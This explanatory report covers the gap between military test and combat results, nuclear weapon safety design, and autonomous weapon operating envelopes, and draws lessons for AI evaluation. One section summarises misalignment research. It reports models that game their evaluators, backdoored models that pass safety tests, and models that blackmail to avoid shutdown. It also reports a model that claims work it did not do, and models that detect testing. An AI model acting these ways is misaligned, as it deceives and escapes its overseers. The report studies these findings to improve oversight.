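In GAO's *Postol's Video Analysis* (1992), experts whom GAO consulted rejected the method, objecting that the cameras were too slow, that one camera cannot measure a distance in three dimensions, and that broadcasters may have spliced footage from different engagements. GAO did not technically review the videos itself. Sullivan and colleagues did examine the method and found the technical objections "largely wanting", because the camera's limits matter much less when a miss is hundreds of metres wide. Stein, Kantelis and Zimmerman later replied that the scoring criteria all but guaranteed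 a verdict of failure. Stein and Kantelis worked for Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer. This criticism of the criteria is stronger for engagements whose scoring depended on how a ground flash was interpreted than for the clear misses.

Patriot's defenders also cited the limited damage on the ground. Charles Zraket, a former president of the research organisation MITRE, told Congress that a Scud carried enough explosive to demolish most houses, so the lack of widespread devastation suggested that something had stopped the warheads. But many Scuds fell in the desert or the sea, and some that no Patriot had engaged also broke up and failed to explode.

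The Army's final figure requires about 26 successes in the 44 engagements, but if Postol and Lewis were even roughly right, no more than about 18 can have succeeded. Their scores still do not prove that Patriot never worked. Even if the filmed engagements were a fair sample, 28 failures in a row would allow a success rate of about 10% by the 3/n rule. A few destroyed warheads would fit both the videos and GAO's evidence, and the records do not support a more precise estimate.

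### Dhahran, 25 February 1991

GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traces the deadliest Patriot failure of the war to a small arithmetic error. The system's clock counted time in tenths of a second and stored the count as a whole number. To predict where a missile would appear next, the computer had to convert that count into seconds. One-tenth has no exact form in binary arithmetic, and the computer kept only 24 bits, so each tenth of a second came out about a ten-millionth of a second short. The error grew for as long as the computer stayed on.

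The radar used the predicted position to set a "range gate", the part of the sky where it searched for the missile. A Scud travels about two kilometres a second, so even a small timing error moved the gate far.

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
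| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

On 11 February, the Patriot project office received Israeli data that showed the gate had shifted by 20% after eight hours. The shift grew in proportion to running time, so after about 20 hours it would reach 50% and the system would lose a Scud. The project office did not do that calculation. Its officials thought the Israeli experience was unusual and assumed that other crews ran their systems for less than eight hours at a stretch.

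They corrected the software and released the new version on 16 February. Five days later, they warned users that "very long run times" could shift the gate, but did not say how many hours that meant. Restarting the computer would have reset the clock in 60 to 90 seconds. A crew that knew the 20-hour limit could have protected itself by restarting every few hours.

On 25 February, a Patriot battery guarding Dhahran air base had been running for more than 100 hours. Its radar looked in the wrong place for an incoming Scud, and the battery did not fire. The missile hit an Army barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. The Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure* puts the number of wounded at 97. The corrected software reached Dhahran the next day, after delays in arranging wartime transport.

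Patriot's designers expected it to operate in Europe and stay in one place for only a few hours before moving, which would have kept the error small. In Saudi Arabia, the Army left batteries in fixed positions to guard bases and cities. American commanders declined to attach data recorders because they feared the devices might shut the system down. The Israelis attached theirs, and the project office learned of the drift from their data.

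### Ukraine: Excalibur and AI-guided drones

Excalibur is an artillery shell that steers by GPS. American troops had used it successfully in Iraq, where the enemy did not jam its signals effectively. In 2024, Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, told Congress that about 70% of the shells hit their targets when Ukraine first used them, but only 6% did six weeks later, after Russian forces had adapted their jamming. The Washington Post reported that year, citing confidential Ukrainian assessments, that the success rate fell below 10% over a period of months and that Ukraine stopped using the shells. The two accounts differ on timing, and neither included a public count of shots, but both describe a large drop. A fall from 70% to 6% raises the average number of shells needed per hit from between one and two to about 17.

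Jamming also cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot. Early in 2025, Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of RUSI, a British defence institute, estimated that 60 to 80% of Ukraine's small piloted attack drones failed to reach their targets. AI guidance is meant to help with the last stretch of the flight. The pilot selects a target, and software on the drone tracks it and steers towards it even if the link fails. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst of Ukraine's drone programmes, reported in 2025 that such autonomy could raise success rates from 10–20% to 70–80%, but this is an estimate. No public trial appears to have compared similar crews flying drones with and without the software against the same kinds of target under the same jamming.

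Russian figures are no more reliable. The U.S. Army War College article *Constraint Breeds Lethality* cites a Russian claim that the Lancet, an attack drone with some automated targeting, hit 77.7% of its targets by mid-2024. Readers can't tell from this figure which launches Russia counted or who judged the hits. The article also describes a Lancet that destroyed a German-built anti-aircraft gun in January 2026, after reconnaissance drones sent the gun's coordinates. That strike shows the weapon can work against a valuable target, but not how often it does. Armed forces have much more reason to publish films of hits than of misses.

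### When combat confirmed or exceeded the tests

Some weapons have done well in combat. In the Falklands War of 1982, most of the Sidewinder missiles that British Sea Harriers fired hit their targets, a far better record than that of the early missiles over Vietnam. This later version of the Sidewinder could home on an aircraft from the front as well as from behind.

Patriot also seems to have intercepted missiles more reliably in the 2003 Iraq war than its operational tests predicted, which runs against the usual pattern. Slate's *How good are those Patriot missiles?* (2003) cites an unnamed Pentagon official who said that the newer PAC-3 interceptor hit 10 of 11 targets in development tests but fewer than half in operational tests, mainly because of computer glitches. Government Executive's *Army claims perfect missile interception record in Iraq war* (2003) reports the Army's claim that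 Patriot stopped all nine Iraqi missiles it engaged that year. The Army had not yet released the data, and Patriot also shot down friendly aircraft. The test and combat records are not directly comparable, because the batteries used older interceptors as well as the PAC-3.

American weapons in general performed very well in the 1991 Gulf War, according to GAO's *Desert Shield/Storm Products*. But GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1997) found that many post-war claims about the F-117 stealth aircraft, the Tomahawk cruise missile and laser-guided bombs were overstated, misleading, inconsistent with the data or impossible to verify.

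Investigators write far more about weapons that fail than about weapons that work, so these cases cannot show the average gap between test and combat performance. They are more useful for showing what causes a gap and whether better testing could have revealed it.

| Cause | Clearest case | Could testers have found it beforehand? |
|---|---|---|
| Different targets or use | Patriot, against a faster missile that broke up, and in batteries that ran for days | Partly: a long endurance run would have exposed the clock error, but a realistic target required good intelligence |
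| Enemy countermeasures | Excalibur | Partly: testers can jam a shell, but they cannot know what the enemy will try next |
| Maintenance and crews | Sparrow and Sidewinder | Yes, with ordinary crews and missiles that had been through normal storage and handling |
| Interacting faults | Mark 14 | Yes, with enough live shots to test again after each repair |
| Wrong scoring | Patriot's "probable kill" signal | Yes, with data recorders and prompt searches on the ground |

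More realistic testing would therefore have prevented much of the worst shortfall. Countermeasures are the main exception. To deal with them, a force needs accurate reports from the field and a way to act on those reports quickly. At Dhahran, the Army had a report and a repair within a week, but did not tell crews clearly what to do while they waited for the repair.

### From model evaluations to real use

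Developers of frontier AI also rely on tests that may not resemble deployment. Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford measured this gap in a medical study of 1,298 people, first released in 2025. Language models identified a relevant condition in about 95% of cases when given written descriptions of the patients. Members of the public who used the same models on the same cases identified a relevant condition in fewer than 35%, no better than people who used their ordinary sources. Users often left out important information or missed the right answer among several suggestions. Neither medical exam questions nor simulated patients had predicted the failure. The models dated from 2024, so the exact figures are weak evidence about current systems, but the method can be repeated on any model.

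Software engineering is a closer comparison to Patriot's scoring problem. In 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI capabilities, gave an AI agent 18 tasks from real software projects. The agent's code passed the projects' automated tests 38% of the time, but none of the passing code that METR reviewed was ready to use without more work. It lacked documentation, adequate tests or acceptable formatting, which the automated tests did not check. In a separate trial that year, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed afterwards that the tools had made them about 20% faster. AI tools have improved a lot since then, so the slowdown may well have disappeared, but the programmers' mistake is still a reason not to judge a tool by its users' impressions.

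*Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the American defence think tank CNAS, surveys research on misalignment and draws out the implications for national security. Misalignment is a different source of error, in which a model learns to pursue something other than what its developers intended. A model with the wrong goal can pass every test in which that goal happens to produce the right behaviour. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to reach a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of an obstacle course. When they moved the coin, the agent still ran to the right. In another experiment, a robot arm that was supposed to grasp an object learned to place itself between the object and the camera, so that the people scoring it thought it had succeeded.

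Repairs can also make a system look safer than it is. The paper describes work at Anthropic, a frontier AI developer, on models that had learned to cheat during training. Standard safety training made them behave well on prompts similar to the safety training prompts, but they remained misaligned on other tasks. Anthropic also built models that behaved normally until a particular trigger appeared, and those models passed standard safety evaluations. Because these were deliberate experiments, they show that such faults can survive testing, but not how common the faults are.

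AI models can also behave worse in tests than in deployment. In a simulated company, leading models regularly resorted to blackmail when an executive planned to shut them down, but the researchers admitted that real deployments were unlikely to combine so many cues for bad behaviour. CNAS concluded in March 2026 that misalignment had so far been more severe in experiments than in deployed systems. It also cited milder failures in conversations representative of real use, where OpenAI's GPT-5 sometimes invented facts or claimed to have done things it had not done, while its written reasoning contradicted what it told the user. Good test results are also harder to trust because models can sometimes tell when they are being tested.

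None of these studies tested a model in combat. An article in War on the Rocks reports that frontier models gave false answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions on the HalluLens benchmark, depending on the model and the task. With a spread that wide, a planning staff cannot assume that a good score on one task will carry over to another. CSIS's *The Pentagon's AI Problem Isn't Algorithms, It's Evaluation* proposes measures closer to military work, such as targeting accuracy, decision time, and whether a model changes its confidence when new intelligence arrives. CNAS wants the government to build test environments that imitate real national security systems, partly because researchers have done little work on whether a military setting makes misaligned behaviour more likely.

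## How do nuclear weapons meet safety standards that tests cannot prove?

Armed forces can learn from a missile that misses its target, but they cannot risk an accidental nuclear detonation to learn whether a weapon is safe. American designers have therefore had to justify very strict safety limits without the trials that would normally support them. They do this by making the weapon respond predictably to an accident, even when nobody can predict the accident. No American nuclear weapon has detonated by accident, but the government took decades to apply this method to weapons it already had.

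### "Always" and "never"

Sandia National Laboratories, which engineers the non-nuclear parts of American nuclear weapons, says the weapons must always work if the president authorises their use and must never work otherwise.

The rules conflict because a device that blocks an accidental detonation can also block an intended one. Suppose the switch between a weapon's power supply and its detonators closes wrongly in one accident in 1,000 and fails to close in one launch in 1,000. If designers add a second, independent switch, power gets through by mistake only when both close wrongly, or once in a million accidents. But both must now close for the weapon to work, so the chance of a dud roughly doubles. Weaver reports in *One in a Million, Given the Accident* that the Army objected for this reason when Sandia engineers wanted another switch on missile warheads in the late 1950s.

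Making a warhead safer can also make it heavier or less powerful. Designers can use an explosive that is very unlikely to go off in a crash or fire, but it holds only about two-thirds as much energy per pound as the usual kind.

Early bombs largely avoided the conflict. Crews kept the nuclear material in a separate capsule and inserted it shortly before use, often during the flight to the target. Plummer and Greenwood (1998), in *The History of Nuclear Weapon Safety Devices*, call this the ultimate in nuclear detonation safety, because no complete weapon existed until the capsule was inserted. As fear of a surprise attack grew, the services wanted weapons that were ready at once, and in the late 1950s designers began sealing the nuclear material inside. Safety then depended on switches, many of which ran on the aircraft's ordinary 28-volt supply. A short circuit or a bored crew member playing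 with the control could operate one.

### From Goldsboro to Thule

On 24 January 1961, a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two hydrogen bombs fell out. One broke apart when it hit the ground, and the other came down by parachute with little damage. Parker Jones, a Sandia engineer, later wrote that the break-up and fall had damaged or activated three of the four safety mechanisms on one of the bombs. A single low-voltage switch, still in its safe position, stopped the firing signal. Jones added that shorted wires and human error had left such switches in the wrong position on other flights.

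The accident exposed a weakness in devices that armed a bomb when they sensed a fall or a change in air pressure. A bomb that falls out of a disintegrating aircraft goes through much the same conditions as one that a crew releases over a target.

In December 1964, a B-58 bomber carrying five nuclear weapons slid off an icy taxiway in Indiana and caught fire. *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme* (Wolfgang, 2012) notes that the original designers had not expected a weapon to be exposed to extreme cold and intense heat in the same accident. In January 1966, a B-52 collided with its refuelling tanker over Palomares, Spain. The conventional explosive in two of the B-52's four bombs went off on impact and scattered radioactive material, and the United States shipped away about 1,400 tons of soil and vegetation. In January 1968, another B-52 crashed near Thule air base in Greenland, and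 fire destroyed all four of its weapons. The next day, the Air Force stopped keeping nuclear-armed bombers in the air.

### The limits of 1968

Officials had already tried to decide how much risk was acceptable. According to Weaver, a Pentagon study in the 1950s assumed that the public would tolerate accidental nuclear explosions about as often as major natural disasters. It recommended limiting the chance of such an explosion to one in 100,000 a year for hydrogen bombs and one in 125 a year for atomic bombs. By the late 1960s, agencies were quoting probabilities without agreeing whether these applied to one weapon or all of them, whether they covered a year or a lifetime, and whether they included the chance of the accident itself.

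Carl Walske chaired the committee that linked the Pentagon with the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency then responsible for making nuclear weapons. In March and April 1968, he sent the commission the limits now known as the Walske criteria. The House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990) reprints the main ones. Ullrich's *Turning Point* (2017) gives a further limit for bombs that have already received their pre-arm signal. A weapon receives this signal at or before launch and cannot arm without it. The last column below applies the 3/n rule for clean test records.

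| Situation | Highest permitted probability of accidental detonation | Clean trials needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Normal storage and operation, before the pre-arm signal | One in a billion per weapon lifetime | 3 billion weapon lifetimes |
| Accident or other abnormal condition, before the pre-arm signal | One in a million per weapon exposed | 3 million weapons put through accidents |
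| Explosive set off at any one point | One in a million | 3 million such explosions |
| After the pre-arm signal, where detonation would endanger the aircraft | One in 1,000 | 3,000 armed bombs |

The third row is the one-point safety rule. A nuclear weapon needs its explosive to go off in a precise, symmetrical way, but a crash or fire is likely to set it off at one spot. The rule limits the chance that such a detonation will produce a nuclear yield greater than four pounds of TNT. Walske also required the nuclear design to provide this safety without a separate safety device.

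A weapon must be both safe and ready to work in normal conditions, but in abnormal ones, such as a fire or a crash, it only has to be safe. Designers can therefore resolve the conflict between "always" and "never" by letting an accident ruin the weapon.

No test programme could demonstrate these limits. For the accident limit alone, testers would have to burn or crush about a hundred times as many weapons as the American stockpile held at its peak of about 31,000. Real accidents provide even less evidence. The United States recorded 32 between 1950 and 1980 without a nuclear detonation, which by itself shows only that the chance of one per accident was probably below about 9%. The upper bound should be even higher, because some of the early accidents involved bombs that lacked their nuclear capsules and so could not have produced a nuclear detonation.

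Donnell (2011) argues in *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety* that no number of destructive tests would be enough to prove a weapon safe, because an accident can combine fire, crushing, shock and stray electricity in any order. Nobody can list all the possible accidents, so testers cannot draw a fair sample of them.

### What designers use in place of tests

At first, engineers calculated the risk by assuming, for example, that soldered joints would melt in a fire and break the circuit, or that a short circuit would disable the weapon. In the late 1960s, a new safety department at Sandia tested such assumptions by burning and damaging real components. Circuit boards melted and connected points that should have stayed separate, and impacts or stray signals forced switches closed. The department put the wreckage in a "burned board room" and showed it to managers and visiting defence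 officials. Plummer and Greenwood write that the earlier approach relied on charred insulation or melted solder to act as a safety device in an accident.

The department's answer, which Sandia developed by 1972, was Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety, or ENDS. It rests on four principles.

- **Isolation.** A metal barrier surrounds the parts that are essential for detonation and keeps out electricity and other energy that could set them off. A perfect barrier would make the weapon useless, so designers leave openings and close each one with a rugged mechanical switch called a strong link.
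- **Incompatibility.** A strong link opens the way only when it receives a pattern that an accident is extremely unlikely to produce, known as the unique signal.
- **Inoperability.** At least one essential part, called a weak link, fails permanently at a lower level of heat or other stress than the barrier and strong links can withstand.
- **Independence.** The weapon has several safety subsystems that should not fail for the same reason.

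The unique signal often consists of 24 steps, each one of two kinds, which allows about 16.8 million patterns. A random sequence would rarely match, but accidents do not produce random sequences. A damaged cable, for example, may send the same pulse repeatedly, so engineers choose patterns unlike anything a natural source would generate. Most strong links also allow only one attempt, because a wrong step locks the mechanism. The weapon does not store the pattern, so damage inside it cannot release it.

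Designers can meet the Walske limits by using subsystems that fail independently. If each of two strong links has a one-in-1,000 chance of failing in an accident, the chance that both fail is one in a million. In normal conditions, designers also count on a third subsystem, which brings the figure to one in a billion. Showing even a one-in-1,000 failure rate statistically would take 3,000 tests without a failure, so engineers combine fewer tests with computer models and established properties of materials, such as melting points.

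The multiplication is open to the same objection as majority voting among several versions of a program, since two strong links that share a weakness could fail together. Designers therefore give the links different mechanisms and triggers. One needs a coded input from a person, while the other responds to the motion of a real flight. Shared weaknesses are easier to look for in physical devices than in software, because an engineer can ask whether one fire or one blow would defeat both links. But Plummer and Greenwood admit that two strong links do not always have separate weak links, partly because there is too little room inside the weapon.

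### What happens in a fire

Wolfgang describes how the design would handle an imaginary transport accident. A vehicle carrying a weapon brings down a power line, and the crash wrecks the weapon's ordinary safety switch. Electricity reaches the outside of the barrier, but neither strong link has received its pattern, so both stay locked and the current cannot reach the firing circuit.

Then the vehicle's fuel catches fire. The strong links can survive considerable heat, but above some temperature engineers can no longer promise that they will stay locked. The weak link fails before that point. It is commonly a capacitor, the part that stores the electrical energy for the detonators, and designers build it from materials with a low melting point. By the time the strong links soften and let current through, the weapon can no longer store the energy it needs to fire.

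Engineers call this the thermal race. Wolfgang compares it to heating an ice cream bar and a steel padlock together. The protection depends only on one part failing at a lower temperature than another, so the weapon does not have to detect the fire, no software has to select a safe mode, and no crew member has to reach a switch.

The reasoning still depends on the strong link and the capacitor both getting hot. In the first generation of these devices, the two were not always close together, so a local hot spot could have damaged the strong link first. Later designers tried to put them side by side. A fire could also set off the conventional explosive and scatter plutonium, which happened at Palomares even without a fire. ENDS prevents the electrical system from triggering a nuclear detonation, and one-point safety limits what an accidental explosion can do, but neither prevents contamination.

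### Locks, crews and assessors

Strong links protect against accidents, but someone who knows the procedure could still try to use a weapon without permission. Nuclear surety, the combined safety, security and control of the weapons, therefore also includes locks and guards. The Nuclear Weapon Archive, a private reference site, describes the main lock, the permissive action link, which prevents anyone from arming the weapon without the correct codes. Two different codes must be entered at nearly the same time, which implements the two-person rule that nobody should be able to arm a nuclear weapon alone. The rule applies the principle of independence to people, and it similarly fails if one person can persuade or deceive the other.

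Sandia also separates the people who check a weapon's safety from those who design it. The assessors have their own managers and funding. They list where a design departs from the safety principles but do not pass or fail it. Donnell writes that only the designers must prove the weapon safe, while everyone else challenges their proof. He concedes that some part of every design falls short of the perfection that "assured safety" implies.

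### How long the repairs took

The last of the 32 accidents happened on 19 September 1980 near Damascus, Arkansas. A repairman dropped a heavy socket down the silo of a Titan II missile. The socket fell about 70 feet, bounced and punctured a fuel tank. More than eight hours later, the fuel vapour exploded, killing one person and throwing the missile out through the silo door. Crews recovered the warhead intact, with no radioactive contamination.

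By then, Sandia's better design was eight years old, but few weapons used it. The first weapon with the full system, an Air Force bomb called the B61-5, entered the stockpile in 1977. The government mostly waited for new weapons to replace old ones, because altering existing weapons was expensive and producing new ones took priority for funding. In 1985, a presidential task group found it "distressing" that officials had known of technical improvements since 1973 but had not begun modifying weapons until 1984.

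In 1990, the House Armed Services Committee asked three physicists, led by Sidney Drell, to review the stockpile. They found that 22 years after Walske's letters, only 52% of weapons had ENDS, and the rest did not meet the government's own criteria. They worried most about the SRAM-A, a short-range missile that sat on bombers ready for take-off, where an engine fire or another aircraft's crash could reach it. Safety experts had repeatedly raised concerns about it since 1974, but the Air Force took it off those bombers only in 1990, after the problem became public.

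The Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Warhead Safety Problems Cited* (1990) reports that Energy Department officials assured senators that spring that all the weapons were now safe, but testimony from the directors of the three weapons laboratories undercut the claim. Faster computers could also now model a warhead in three dimensions, and the results showed that some warheads had a higher risk of accidental detonation than the older two-dimensional models had suggested.

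Drell's panel blamed the review process for part of the delay. The military service that used a weapon chaired the groups that reviewed its safety, and many of their members depended on that service for promotion. The panel proposed independent "red teams" that could take a dispute directly to the secretaries of defence and energy. It also wanted to require designers to prove a weapon safe, so that a lack of evidence of danger would no longer be enough.

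Later changes dealt with most of the panel's concerns. *Nuclear Weapons Safety*, by the Los Alamos Study Group, which campaigns on nuclear policy, credits much of this to the retirement of old weapons. In 1998, the oldest weapons still had no strong links that responded to a unique signal. In 2012, Wolfgang wrote that all modern American weapon systems followed the ENDS principles.

Kidder told Congress in *Assessment of the Safety of US Nuclear Weapons* that the nuclear safety record over 45 years had been perfect. No accident had caused a nuclear detonation, but little of that record is due to ENDS, since most of the serious accidents happened before any weapon had it. Ending airborne alert probably contributed more. Drell's panel found no accident after 1968 in which an American weapon had scattered plutonium, and the first weapon with ENDS arrived nine years later. Keeping weapons out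 of aircraft reduced the number of accidents, which the Walske limit for abnormal conditions does not address.

### Do organisations wear their safeguards down?

The political scientist Scott Sagan examined American nuclear accidents and false alarms in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He drew on the sociologist Charles Perrow's argument that serious accidents are bound to happen when a system's parts interact in complex ways and there is little time to intervene. Sagan thought organisations made the problem worse, because safety competes with their other goals and people who expect blame have reason to hide mistakes that others could learn from.

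He also argued that an added safeguard can create a new danger. The bomber that crashed near Thule had been watching the base's early-warning radar so that commanders could tell a radar failure from an attack. If its bombs had detonated, commanders might have lost contact with both the radar and the aircraft and concluded that a Soviet attack had begun.

Todd La Porte and other researchers at Berkeley were more hopeful. They had studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power stations that did dangerous work with very few serious accidents. They attributed this to constant training, overlapping checks, leaders who prioritised safety, and a habit of letting the person closest to a problem act on it regardless of rank. La Porte replied to Sagan that he and his colleagues had described how such organisations operated and had never promised that accidents would not happen.

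The unbroken record cannot settle this dispute, because 32 accidents are too few to distinguish a very safe system from a lucky one. The delays in addressing safety problems are more informative. Drell's panel praised the care and professionalism of the troops who handled the weapons, as the Berkeley researchers might have expected. It also found that serious problems had been neglected for at least a decade, which fits Sagan's account. Both findings can be true, because careful crews do not control when repairs are funded.

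People can also lose knowledge of a weapon while its hardware stays sound. Weaver reports that the laboratories lost much of their experience between the early 1990s, when work on new weapons stopped, and the mid-2000s, when engineers began to refurbish the W76 warhead. The new team had to work out why its predecessors had made their choices. In 2008, a maintenance crew at a Wyoming missile silo found signs of a fire that had burned unnoticed five days earlier.

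### What carries over to AI

Isolation has the closest counterpart in AI. A developer can run an AI agent on computers with no internet connection, or withhold the passwords it would need to move money or change important software. If the barrier works, it protects against the model however the model behaves. But as with a weapon, a model cut off from everything is of little use. Each connection that makes it useful is a gap in the barrier that needs something like a strong link.

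Developers can copy the unique signal only in part. They can require a code from separate hardware before an agent takes an irreversible step, perhaps with the code split between two people. But engineers designed the unique signal to resist accidental causes such as lightning and damaged wires, while a capable agent might search for the code or persuade someone to enter it. Permissive action links and the two-person rule are a better comparison because they exist to stop intelligent people, but engineers cannot derive a failure rate for either from the properties of materials.

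Numerical limits can carry over to AI if developers apply them to narrowly defined events. Testers can count how often an agent reaches a network outside its permissions, but catastrophes caused by a model are much harder to count because nobody has agreed what would qualify. The one-point rule avoided this difficulty by specifying both the trigger and the result, including a threshold of four pounds of TNT. To multiply the failure rates of two barriers, developers would also need evidence that one clever action could not defeat both.

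Independent assessment does not require new science. The nuclear example suggests that assessors should have their own budget and a direct route to senior officials, and that the developer should have to prove its case to the assessors.

In a burning nuclear weapon, the heat that threatens the locks also destroys the weak link, a part the weapon cannot work without. Nobody has found an equivalent for neural networks, a condition that reliably accompanies dangerous behaviour and also stops the network from working. A model uses the same weights to help with a task and to cause harm. Cutting the power to a data centre would stop the computers in it, but someone or something must first decide that the model is dangerous, and copies elsewhere would keep running. Developers can therefore adopt much of the barrier around a nuclear weapon, but not the mechanism that makes the weapon safe after the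 barrier fails.

### Have AI developers lowered the standard?

Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, accuse AI developers of abandoning an approach to safety that nuclear technology helped to create. Both work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. Under this approach, a society first decides how much risk it will tolerate, and engineers then show whether a system stays within that limit. They trace the idea to Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who proposed that nuclear power should cause no more than about 100 deaths a year per million people.

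They say that AI developers now make both decisions themselves and use competition with China to justify looser limits. Their main comparison is with safety integrity levels, which engineers use to grade protective systems. A system at the strictest level may fail no more than once in every 10,000 times it is needed. Frontier AI developers instead claim, for example, that a model will not cause a large-scale catastrophe, without giving a probability or saying what would count as one.

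Khlaaf and West also object to general tests of what a model can do. Aviation regulators certify a specific aircraft design against specific requirements, and no test certifies vehicles in general. Khlaaf and West fear that officials who hear familiar terms such as "safety case" will wrongly assume an AI system has met military standards.

The history of nuclear weapons supports their demand for defined limits better than their account of how past limits were set. They write that broad democratic deliberation largely established American safety thresholds. For nuclear weapons, one official set the limits in letters to another agency, after an earlier study's guess about what the public would accept. Nearly half the stockpile still failed to meet those limits in 1990, when Drell's panel wrote that "How safe is safe enough?" had no clear answer. MIL-STD-882E, which they cite, sets no maximum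 level of danger. An explicit threshold can also be lax. Starr's upper limit, applied to the whole U.S. population, would permit about 34,000 deaths a year.

They also separate safety from misuse more sharply than nuclear engineers do, arguing that tests of whether a model could help an attacker do not address safety hazards in the traditional sense. But the Pentagon's 1984 nuclear safety standards required measures against both accidents and deliberate, unauthorized arming or launch. Testing whether a model could help someone build a weapon addresses a concern that belongs to nuclear surety, even if it does not replace testing for a particular military use.

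Khlaaf and West reject average human performance as a safety threshold because AI systems fail in different and less predictable ways than people do. But if a person does the job now, keeping that person also carries a risk, and a commander needs to know which risk is larger. Khlaaf and West's objection is strongest where thousands of copies of one model do the work, since a single flaw could produce the same error in all of them at once.

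### AI in nuclear command

Governments have been more cautious about AI in nuclear command, the system of people, sensors and communications through which a president learns of an attack and can order a launch. The Biden administration promised in its 2022 *Nuclear Posture Review* to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Britain and France made similar commitments that year. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping of China affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

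A new administration can replace a posture review, but Congress gave the principle a firmer basis in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025. The act states that, as a matter of American policy, AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the requirement for positive human action to carry out a president's decision.

These commitments still allow AI to sort satellite data or summarise warnings. The American promise covers such work only by requiring a person to take part in the critical steps, and that person may have only minutes to judge whether a warning is real. If two officers must agree but both rely on the same model's summary, they provide much less protection than two independent checks.

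## Can limits on where and when a system acts replace proof of its behaviour?

The barrier around a nuclear weapon keeps out stray electricity in any accident. Commanders apply similar reasoning to weapons that select their own targets. When they cannot predict how a weapon will behave in every situation, they restrict the situations in which it may act. The stated limits on place, time, target, task and conditions are called the system's operating envelope.

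Limits let a force use a weapon on weaker evidence, but someone still has to show that the weapon will stay within those limits and that its mistakes there would be tolerable. Suppose 300 trials without a failure have shown that a weapon's failure rate is probably below 1% per engagement. At 1%, a weapon limited to ten engagements has about a one-in-ten chance of failing at least once, while one used in 1,000 engagements will almost certainly fail at least once. Even if the trials were misleading and the weapon is wrong every time, the cap still limits it to ten wrong attacks.

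Each kind of limit deals with a different failure.

| Limit | What it bounds | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Area | Who and what a mistake can reach | Mistakes inside the area |
| Duration | How far conditions can change after the commander's last look | A mistake in the first minute |
| Target type | The kinds of object the weapon may attack | Lookalikes, and people near a real target |
| Number of engagements | The total damage from a repeated fault | The first wrong shot |
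| Speed of action | How much can happen before someone reacts | Attacks too fast for a slower defence |
| Presence of civilians | How many bystanders a mistake could kill | Civilians whom nobody has noticed |
| Operator veto | Errors that an operator recognises in time | Errors that look correct on the screen |

A human veto depends more on attention than the other limits do, and it helps little if the operator has no time to use it, as Patriot crews found with their automatic mode in 2003. A cap on the number of shots a system can fire works even if nobody has noticed a problem.

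### Three weapons and their envelopes

American warships have carried the Phalanx gun since 1980 as a last defence against anti-ship missiles. In automatic mode, it finds, tracks and fires at targets without an order for each one. Its shells are effective only to about a mile, and its computer looks for objects approaching the ship within a set range of speeds. The gun has no friend-or-foe (IFF) check, so the crew must keep friendly aircraft away from it. The crew can also stop it from firing.

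These limits did not fully contain the harm on 25 February 1991, when the Phalanx on the frigate USS *Jarrett* fired at chaff, a cloud of metal strips that the battleship USS *Missouri* had released to confuse an incoming missile. A few rounds hit the *Missouri*, two or three miles away, though nobody was hurt. The limits restricted which objects the gun would engage, but not where its rounds went if they missed.

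The Aegis combat system controls longer-range missiles on American cruisers and destroyers, so distance limits it much less. Crews instead write rules that describe a threat by features such as its speed, altitude, heading and IFF reply. When an object matches a rule, the system can alert the crew, prepare a shot for approval or fire automatically, depending on the setting. A captain may want to approve every shot in crowded waters but allow automatic fire during a mass attack in the open ocean. Crews can therefore adapt the limits to the situation, but a wrong setting can remove much of the protection.

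Israel's Harpy is a loitering weapon that flies to a patrol area, searches for radar transmissions that match those of enemy air defences, and dives on the source. It can stay in the air for hours, so its safety depends heavily on being restricted to one type of target. Houses and cars do not transmit like an air-defence radar. But the Harpy cannot detect people standing beside the radar, and the crew that launched it may have no recent view of the site. A later relative, the Harop, carries a camera and a radio link that let an operator approve or abort an attack.

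Phalanx identifies its targets crudely but acts close to the ship for a few seconds at a time. The Harpy searches a much larger area for much longer, so it needs a more distinctive target.

### The directive's time-and-area clause

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 requires some limits of this kind. Under the 2023 version, testing must give sufficient confidence that a weapon will complete its engagements within a time frame and area "consistent with commander and operator intentions". A weapon that cannot do so must end the engagement or get more operator input before continuing.

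The clause sets no maximum number of minutes or square kilometres, because suitable limits for a naval gun would make a patrolling drone useless. It does require a fallback, either ending the engagement or contacting an operator. Ending the engagement is safe only if the force can tolerate leaving the target alone. Contacting an operator requires a working radio link, and armed forces often want autonomy because they expect the enemy to jam that link. The weapon must also detect when it is about to exceed its limits. An onboard clock can do this for time, but position is harder to establish when GPS is unreliable.

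The directive's exemption from senior review for supervised defensive weapons is also an envelope. Phalanx fits the exemption, although the directive does not name the gun. Regional commanders need specific approval to use or modify an exempt weapon outside the exemption's conditions. The Navy would therefore need senior review before using Phalanx to attack vehicles ashore autonomously, even though the gun has defended ships for decades.

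### The Red Cross proposal and the Geneva talks

The International Committee of the Red Cross wants tighter limits in a binding treaty. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) supports a ban on using autonomous weapons whose effects in an attack cannot be anticipated and limited. It would also ban weapons triggered by a person's presence, because they might attack wounded or surrendering soldiers, whom the law protects.

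Other autonomous weapons could be limited to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and missiles. The ICRC contrasts these with a civilian bus, which may be a lawful target while it carries soldiers but regains its protection when they get off, perhaps before the weapon arrives. A tank is much less likely to change status during a weapon's flight.

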